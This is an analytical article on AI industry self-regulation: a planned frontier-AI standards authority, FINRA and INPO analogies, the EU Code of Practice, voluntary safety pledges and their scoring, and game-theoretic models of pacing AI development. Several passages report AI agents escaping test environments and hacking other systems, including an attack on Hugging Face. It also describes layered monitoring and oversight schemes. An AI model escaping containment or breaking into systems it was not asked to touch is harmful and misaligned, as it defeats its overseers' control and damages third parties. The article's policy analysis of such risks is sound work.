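The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might do part of this work. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, called for an American organization, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that by late September the three companies had provisionally named their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

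The Authority would support outside tests, certify auditors, and set rules for reporting safety and security incidents. According to Li, it would also specify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. Its founders might hire Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, or Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, for a leading position.

The plan originally included federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new AI regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator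 under White House control, because companies already have internal safety systems that auditors could build on.

The Authority's powers and scope were still unsettled. Its planners had not explained what would happen to a company that failed a test or refused to take one. They had not decided how to divide work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which may lack the resources to keep up. They expected Meta and many open-weight developers to be outside the Authority's scope at first. The Authority would decide how capable a model must be before it needs testing.

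A high threshold would spare small companies the expense, but it could also leave the three sponsors judging only one another. A low threshold could make the sponsors' rules a condition of entering the market. Li reports fears that open-weight developers would have little say in either case. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organization would solve the problem, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes created new bodies mainly to respond to public concern.

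The Authority had apparently not launched by early December. Meanwhile, the White House Accord, a set of voluntary pledges, has made it more urgent to decide who may certify auditors. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the Accord as a path toward self-regulation.

### Brokers and nuclear plants

The planners' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers. Another model is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Both are private organizations funded by the companies they oversee, but each has the backing of a government agency.

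| | FINRA | INPO | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Nearly all firms that sell securities to the American public | All operators of American nuclear power plants | Undecided |
| **Pressure on members** | Fines, suspension or exclusion from the business | Poor grades in front of other chief executives, higher insurance costs | Undecided |
| **Government power** | The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and reviews its penalties | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant | None so far |

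FINRA's power comes from the law. Congress set up supervised self-regulation for brokers in 1938, and a firm that loses its FINRA membership generally can no longer sell securities to the public. If the AI authority expelled a company, the company might lose only a certificate.

The evidence on brokers is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) found that about 7 percent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Those with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but many soon joined another firm in the industry. These figures show the limits of the system, but not how much worse advisers would behave without it.

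Industry control can also weaken enforcement. In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police Nasdaq dealers, some of whom had coordinated prices at investors' expense. The dealers had too much influence over the organization that was supposed to supervise them. This is an argument for keeping the sponsors' employees off the board that decides whether an AI model passes.

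The US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends experienced engineers to inspect plants and grades the results. It shares the grades with the industry's chief executives but not with the public, so a badly run company faces embarrassment among its peers. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains that utilities accepted this because they believed one more serious accident could turn the public against every nuclear plant in the country. AI developers have a similar reason to worry about their least careful competitor.

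Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed it in 1987, after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to change the plant's management. Rees concluded that INPO was effective partly because a government regulator had powers that INPO lacked.

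Between 1980 and 2002, the output of American nuclear plants rose from about 56 percent of the maximum possible to about 90 percent, and emergency shutdowns became far less common. INPO was not solely responsible for these improvements, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) linked the later sale and consolidation of plants to a 10 percent rise in output. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. Inspectors from both INPO and the government had missed it.

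INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety organization, is probably the better model for getting engineers to speak frankly, while FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, is probably the better model for making companies comply. But nuclear utilities in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so they could show a visiting engineer everything without losing customers. AI developers compete directly and would need stricter confidentiality. They also have no equivalent, at least in the United States, of the regulator that can close a nuclear plant.

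### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's common standard, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, is backed by its AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act generally identifies as those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers that sign this chapter promise to test for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control, to decide in advance which risks are unacceptable, and to report serious incidents.

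Developers covered by the AI Act must comply with it whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. Those that sign can use the Code to show that they comply, while those that refuse must show it another way. This makes the Code a natural standard for companies to settle on, because each knows that the regulator will accept it and that many rivals will use it.

| Developer | Response to the Code in 2025 |
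|---|---|
| **OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral** | Signed all of it |
| **xAI, now part of SpaceXAI** | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| **Meta** | Refused, citing legal uncertainty and demands that it said went beyond the Act |
| **Leading Chinese developers** | Not on the Commission's first list of signatories |

Musk's company objected to the copyright rules but not to the safety chapter. If the Commission had required companies to accept every chapter or none, it might have lost the company's signature on safety over a dispute about copyright. The separate chapters are a useful precedent for the AI authority. Its sponsors could let a rival adopt the rules for reporting incidents before it accepted outside tests.

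The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €3 billion, far more than any penalty the American companies are likely to impose on one another.

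The first big test involves OpenAI and Anthropic, which evidently still face scrutiny despite signing the Code. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, after each disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. On December 4, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

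The cases may expose a gap in the law. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers tests a company runs before releasing a model. If they are right, the Act could punish a company for selling a dangerous model but not for losing control of one in its own lab. In October, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with developers on better practices for that stage. These could later become formal standards, but the paper does not seek to make them compulsory.

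## Joint pledges and whether companies keep them

Developers can be fined for breaking the EU's rules on AI, but they usually risk only embarrassment if they break a joint pledge. AI companies have backed at least five prominent safety pledges since 2023, and none of the five sets a penalty for ignoring it.

| Pledge | Companies | Main promises | Deadline | Sharing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
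| **White House commitments, July and September 2023** | 7, then 8 more | Test models before release, protect their weights, reward people who report flaws, publish their limits | None | Tell other companies and governments about risks and attempts to get around safeguards |
| **Seoul commitments, May 2024** | 16 | Publish a plan for severe risks, and stop if the risks stay too high | February 2025 | Work toward sharing, and give trusted bodies details unfit for publication |
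| **White House Accord, September 2026** | 6 | Set up controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 | Meet regularly to agree on standards |
| **Paris Call, November 2026** | 10 | Disclose risks, support outside tests, be able to shut models down | None | Publish test results in a common format, and share warnings of serious incidents |
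| **Dumfries House Principles, December 2026** | No agreed list | Ten general principles | None | No specific duty announced |

### Who promised what

The first seven signatories, in July 2023, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more joined that September, including Nvidia and Cohere, and Apple followed in July 2024. The July 2023 wording covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company slightly behind the leader could release a new model that the pledge did not cover. The September wording covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. Signatories also promised to create or join a forum for sharing safety practices, and four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum five days after the July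 2023 ceremony.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks a company would find intolerable and what it would do as a model approached them. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes Britain's technology secretary, who stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had also agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. But each company chose its own limits, so one with very permissive limits could keep its promise while taking large risks.

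President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board receives all their reports. Companies should also make sure their models don't hack into other systems. Three of the six signatories had recently disclosed that their models had escaped test environments.

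The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the six companies agreed on some with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "aim" to convene the board committee by the same date. Auditors hired by December 31 may start work a month before there are standards to audit against. Because the standards are internal, two companies could both pass while doing different things. The companies set no date for finishing an audit.

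The Paris Call covers more subjects, but in looser language. In the text published as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to build ways of shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support outside tests "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a developer that allows few tests today could argue that it doesn't have to allow more. The clause on incidents is weaker still, because signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing timely warnings between companies and governments, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

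Six governments and ten companies signed on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch list a day later had nine governments and nine companies, with Sakana AI of Japan no longer included. Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles hosted in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes them as a framework of human values that includes "prudence at the frontier" and is not meant to prescribe regulation. It is unclear which companies they apply to. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC for a list of signatories that includes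 Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. But Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the principles carry no list of signatories. If there is no list, it would be hard to accuse any particular company of breaking them.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four other pledges. Google and Meta signed the first three, and Microsoft signed all but the Accord. Zhipu, which signed in Seoul, is the only Chinese developer on any of the original signatory lists.

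### What an unenforced promise can do

Economists call a promise that requires no sacrifice to make and that nobody can enforce *cheap talk*. Such promises do not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by breaking its promise.

Nonbinding pledges are most useful when companies want to match one another and only need to agree on a standard. A company may be willing to write a safety framework but unsure what to include. A pledge that lists the contents gives every company the same standard, and none gains by departing from it.

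The stag hunt is a harder case. Two states would both hold back if they trusted each other, but Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that promising to hold back may not create that trust. With the payoffs used earlier, a state that secretly plans to build gets 3 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival builds. It wants its rival to hold back, so it will promise restraint whether or not it means it, and the promise should carry no information. When Gary Charness tested this experimentally in 2000, people were more trusting than the theory suggests. Most pairs reached the better outcome when one player could announce a choice before making it. This is encouraging, but the players risked only small sums.

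A pledge can change the payoffs if breaking it is embarrassing. Suppose that outsiders discover a breach with probability p, and that the scandal costs the company R. With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, a company gains at most 2 by cutting corners, so it does better to keep its promise when

p × R > 2.

If outsiders discover one breach in four, the loss from a scandal has to exceed 8. If they discover four in five, it only has to exceed 2.5. Precise wording raises p. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but the 2023 signatories' promise to "advance privacy" is too vague for anyone to say exactly when a company has broken it.

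Secrecy makes it harder to hold companies to their pledges. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others accepted a voluntary framework that lets the US government review their most advanced models, but the administration did not plan to publish it, Fortune (2026) reported. Outsiders cannot accuse a company of breaking terms they haven't seen, and smaller developers cannot copy those terms.

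Pledges can also prepare the way for laws by showing which duties companies can carry out. The White House called the 2023 commitments a "bridge to government action". President Biden's executive order on AI followed that October, though President Trump revoked it in 2025. The Seoul frameworks have had a more lasting effect. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. These fines are small for a company with billions in revenue, but the Seoul pledge carried none.

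### Scoring the 2023 commitments

The oldest of these pledges has been checked in the most detail. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the pledge's own words. They looked for public evidence from each of the 16 signatories up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

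The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. Membership helped companies earn points for sharing information, but each question is worth only 3.3 percentage points, so this explains little of the gap of more than 30 points.

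The results on sharing information show how much easier it is to join a forum than to use it.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| **Join a forum on safety standards and practices** | 16 |
| **Give other companies information that is not public** | 9 |
| **Belong to a forum that exchanges information about risks** | 7 |
| **Give governments information that is not public** | 2 |

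All 16 companies earned the first point by joining a consortium run by the American AI safety institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the last point, by agreeing to let the institute test their models directly. Meta argued that it had kept its promise to share information by publishing details of its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only what companies shared beyond such published details.

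A company got zero on a question if the researchers found no public evidence, even if it had done what it promised. A company that did 24 of the 30 things but published proof of only 15 would score 50 percent, the same as one that did 15 and published proof of them all. The scores measure openness as well as conduct, though with one exception the commitments had not required companies to publish anything. The rule is fair for commitments such as offering rewards for reporting flaws, which are useless if nobody knows about them, but it is harsher on the protection of model weights, where publishing the details could help a thief.

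Protecting model weights got the lowest score of any commitment, but the paper gives two different averages for it, 17 percent and 22.9 percent. They differ because the text lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points, while a table shows it with full marks. Either way, most of the companies had published nothing showing that they were protecting their weights.

Other scoring choices made companies look better. A company that made no audio or images still got four points for promising to label them, which added 13 percentage points to its total. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although the encryption in its messaging apps makes abuse harder to detect.

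Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define success, set different duties for different kinds of company, and require public progress reports. The Accord defines success more clearly than the 2023 commitments, since hiring an auditor is a specific action. But its auditors report to a committee of the company's board, so the public depends on what the company chooses to release.

### Checking the Seoul promises

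It is easy to check whether a company has published a safety framework. By the February 2025 deadline, four more companies had joined the original 16 signatories. That spring, METR counted 12 of the 20 with published frameworks.

Some companies were late or did only part of what they had promised. Musk's xAI released a draft at the deadline, but it covered only unspecified future models. The company promised a final version within three months, missed that date, as the watchdog group the Midas Project noticed in May, and published the document in August. That month, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its safety work, because the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had come late. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The pledge gave critics a text to cite against both companies and may have led xAI to publish sooner, though it cost neither company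 any money.

Publishing a framework is weak evidence that it is good. In late 2025, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray, Simeon Campos and Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI judged all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all the frameworks would have scored 52 percent, so companies could have improved a lot by copying their rivals. Most frameworks did not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specify what level of capability would make the company pause, so outsiders cannot tell when the promise to stop applies. The criteria were demanding, since AI developers have far less accident data than airlines for calculating risk.

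The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, with experts grading companies in areas ranging from risk assessment to governance. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. The institute's campaign against superintelligence may influence what it counts as adequate, but its ranking of the American companies is close to that of Wang and colleagues.

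Meta's ratings differ greatly depending on what is measured. It scored 67 percent on keeping the vague promises of 2023, but experts gave it a D when they assessed whether its precautions were good enough. Both results can be right, because a company can keep an undemanding promise and still be unsafe.

None of these studies shows whether the pledges changed anything. The first group of companies to sign in 2023 scored 69 percent on average and the second group 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. To measure the effect of a pledge, researchers need to follow companies that signed and companies that didn't, over several years.

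### The chemical industry's experience

Andrew King and Michael Lenox used that kind of evidence in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared that the public would blame the whole industry, and a few years later their trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care. Members had to follow codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and handling dangerous processes. But the association relied on members' own reports and peer pressure. It had no compulsory outside inspections or explicit penalties.

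King and Lenox used government data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. The program's members improved more slowly than companies outside it. King and Lenox concluded that some members were using the program's reputation to hide poor performance, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

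The kind of company that joined might have improved slowly even without the program. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study with data up to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Lenox and Jennifer Nash had found in 2003 that Responsible Care attracted heavier polluters, while a forestry program that did expel members attracted cleaner companies. The threat of expulsion therefore affects who joins as well as how members behave.

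A second study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, also from 2013, was much more favorable to the program. It estimated that membership cut the number of accidents at a plant by 69 percent. Accidents are rare, so this figure is less certain than the one for pollution, but the contrast is plausible because companies had more reason of their own to follow the safety codes than the pollution codes. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, whereas emissions harm neighbors who may never notice.

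If AI companies behave similarly, pledges will work best against failures that are sudden, visible and expensive for the company responsible. The Accord's clause on hacking is therefore among those most likely to succeed, since a model breaking into another business is that kind of failure. Pledges would do less about harm that builds up slowly, such as a gradual weakening of human oversight, or harm to people who cannot trace its source. Leading AI companies can also watch one another more easily than chemical companies could, because there are far fewer of them. But unlike chemical companies, they believe that next year's products might decide who leads the industry for good, which may give them a stronger reason to break a pledge.

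The trade association made certification by independent auditors a condition of membership in the 2000s. The Accord has required auditors from the beginning, but a company that never hired one would lose only its reputation for keeping its word.

### The dispute over voluntary pledges

The signatories' best argument for voluntary pledges is speed. Seven companies accepted the 2023 commitments immediately, whereas the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Voluntary pledges also let companies try different methods before a government fixes one in law and follow similar rules in several countries. At the signing of the Accord, Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Robles (2026)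 reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Critics reply that the public may mistake a promise for protection. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call was too weak, and the text sets no common limit on risk for companies. Wang and colleagues warn that a pledge can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Pledges may also take the place of laws. The White House signed the Accord after its own plan for a regulator had stalled, and a politician who can point to six signatures is under less pressure to revive that plan.

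The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen without the pledges. A weak pledge does harm if it delays a good law that would otherwise pass next year, but if Congress would otherwise argue for several years, the pledge at least gives employees, journalists and investors something definite to hold a company to. The record supports both sides, since the Seoul frameworks led to a law in California, while the 2023 commitments have not led to a federal one. The Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

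The chemical industry's experience suggests a compromise. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a 1986 law, also a response to Bhopal, required plants to report their toxic emissions every year. The law did not regulate how companies ran their plants, and it applied whether or not they had joined the program. A similar law for AI could require every large developer to report the same few facts, such as how many times its models had entered systems without permission and whether an auditor had found its controls working. Companies could still make voluntary promises, and outsiders could use the reports to check them.

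## Slowing down when a rival may not

Hiring an auditor costs an AI company some money, but a company that slows down could lose its lead. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The heads of several leading American developers endorsed it in September 2026, but a company that slows down first has to trust that its rivals will do the same. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government to make them.

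### Two companies and a safety threshold

In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Progress accumulates, so a company that races for two years gains two units of capability. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold. When the more capable one is above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pausing doesn't remove this risk immediately, because an AI system above the threshold stays dangerous until the threshold rises to its level.

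A company's yearly profit depends on both companies' capabilities:

profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

Here α is greater than β, so both earn more when both advance equally. Let r be the rate at which they discount future profits, and suppose that the risk of disaster above the threshold is a constant λ per year. Two companies that start level at the threshold can race together, or they can pace together by advancing at speed g and staying exactly on the threshold. In multiples of their starting yearly profit, the two choices are worth:

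racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the yearly disaster risk λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). If g is 0.4 and α − β is 0.05, profits grow by 5 percent a year with racing and 2 percent with pacing. A disaster risk of 0.03 a year cancels the 3-point difference, and at any higher risk both companies would rather pace.

### Why a shared preference is not enough

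The two companies may still race. If they are equally advanced and only one slows down, it loses profit without reducing the danger, because the other company's model still rises above the threshold.

A company that is ahead can reduce the danger by slowing down, but it loses more if it does so alone. Its profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)α, while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Slowing down against a rival that always races is therefore worthwhile only when λ exceeds (1 − g)α. With α at 0.15 and β at 0.10, that cutoff is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 a year, three times the risk at which both companies start to prefer pacing.

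The next table uses these numbers and a discount rate of 0.20. The last column shows which behavior can be an equilibrium when each company responds only to current capabilities and the safety threshold.

| Risk of disaster per year | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.02** | 5.9 | 5.6 | Only racing |
| **0.05** | 5.0 | 5.6 | Racing or pacing |
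| **0.10** | 4.0 | 5.6 | Only pacing |

At a risk of 0.02, no agreement to pace forever can hold. A company that breaks it and races faces the same danger as if both raced, and it earns at least as much, since its rival cannot get ahead. At 0.05, the companies are in something like a stag hunt, because each would pace if the other did but race if the other raced. The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, here 0.06, the profit growth that a company recovers when its rival slows down too. The more one company's progress hurts the other, the wider the range of risks at which they may race although both would prefer not to.

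A company that slows down alone can lose very little. In one of the paper's examples, a company slightly ahead of its rival would lose only about 1.5 percent of its expected profits by slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing again. It races from the start because even that small loss is enough to deter it.

Fudenberg and Koh describe how pacing can begin when one company is ahead. The leader stops or slows, the follower races until it catches up, and then both advance with the threshold. The leader may race a little further before pausing, but it then gives up its advantage in return for a safer future. It won't do this if safety is too far behind, because a long pause would mean giving up a lot of growth while its existing model remained dangerous. Companies that wait until they are far above the threshold may therefore no longer want to stop.

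The threat of a permanent race can also keep both companies pacing, as permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat is credible because racing is then the best response to a rival that races. Pacing can last under this threat if and only if both companies prefer it to a race.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier in this model because companies give up less growth by staying safe when the threshold rises quickly. If g rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the two cutoffs fall to 0.015 and 0.045, so at a risk of 0.05 permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. This result is more encouraging than those from models of risk compensation, but here the threshold rises by itself and everybody knows where it is. Real companies decide how much safety research to do, and they disagree about how much danger their AI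 models already pose.

The model also has only two companies. With five, a company that slowed down could leave four others to advance the frontier. On the other hand, Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits as the cost of a disaster. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### When companies hide their progress

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may discover too late that an agreement has been broken. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay, L, before a new capability becomes public and starts to affect profits and risk. A company that secretly races for L years gains a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if its rival starts racing as soon as the rival finds out.

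With the numbers above and a disaster risk of 0.05, their formula implies that pacing can hold only if the delay is at most about 26 months. At a risk of 0.035, the limit is just under six months. These limits shrink as the industry speeds up. If every yearly rate in the first example were ten times as high, the limit would be 2.6 months. The length of the delay makes no difference at very low risks, where companies race anyway, or above the upper cutoff, where they can sustain pacing through any delay.

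A company can therefore benefit from being less secretive. If it commits to revealing its internal progress, its rivals have less reason to fear that it is racing in private. It needs to disclose how capable its unreleased models are, but not how it built them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could provide this information.

*Racing to the Precipice* seems to suggest the opposite, since public knowledge of capabilities often made the race in its model more dangerous. But each team in that model chooses its level of safety once and cannot punish a rival for speeding up. Openness can encourage two close rivals to cut corners if they have no agreement, but it can also help them keep an agreement they have made.

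The evaluators would have to be hard to influence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators paid a fifth as much as the engineers they sit beside may eventually apply for a job at the company, while those on similar pay would probably depend on money from people with a stake in it. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

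### The call to pace the frontier

OpenAI had already briefly stopped training its models by the end of July 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach at Hugging Face had forced the pause, according to Axios. The 1,386 employees who eventually signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wanted a way to slow the whole industry instead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and serious controls to prevent further incidents.

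*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which showed that a group of AI agents could pursue a goal fanatically and hack systems nobody had asked them to touch. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

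Amodei thought that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models provide plenty of evidence, so Amodei believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The essay's plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of its rivals.
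2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The response was unusually quick. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed that afternoon, and in the evening Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Altman's promise that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman did not think companies had to wait for new laws before addressing safety.

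Public agreement can help if the companies are in the middle range of the model, where each slows down if it expects the others to, but it doesn't bind any of them to do so. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was a bid for favorable regulation or an election-season trick.

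Anthropic had its own doubts about acting alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) relays the company's remark that a pause by one laboratory would change who was ahead without starting the wider deliberation that was missing. Karpf was more suspicious, arguing that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic and could be revised whenever they hindered the company. As evidence, Karpf noted that Anthropic was not worried enough to delay going public.

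Amodei's plan would let companies in democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so that Chinese projects don't pull ahead. Amodei later said this lead was rarely more than six to twelve months. With so short a lead, these companies could hardly gain an extra year or two unless China slowed down as well.

### Anthropic's six weeks and 14 days

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, in which he proposed a law with rules for risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier. He also announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted more time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. No incident had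 prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on making models more capable to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei's proposed law would initially set this wait at 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen it.

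Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and it would be half of a three-month lead. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic continues its other research in the meantime. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The waiting periods have a larger effect in the group's median estimates, provided they stay in force as AI speeds up its own development.

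| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to AI that can fully automate AI research | Delay to AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| **60 to 90 days** | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. A 60-day wait delayed it by only 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so they don't independently confirm each other. Both are far below the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

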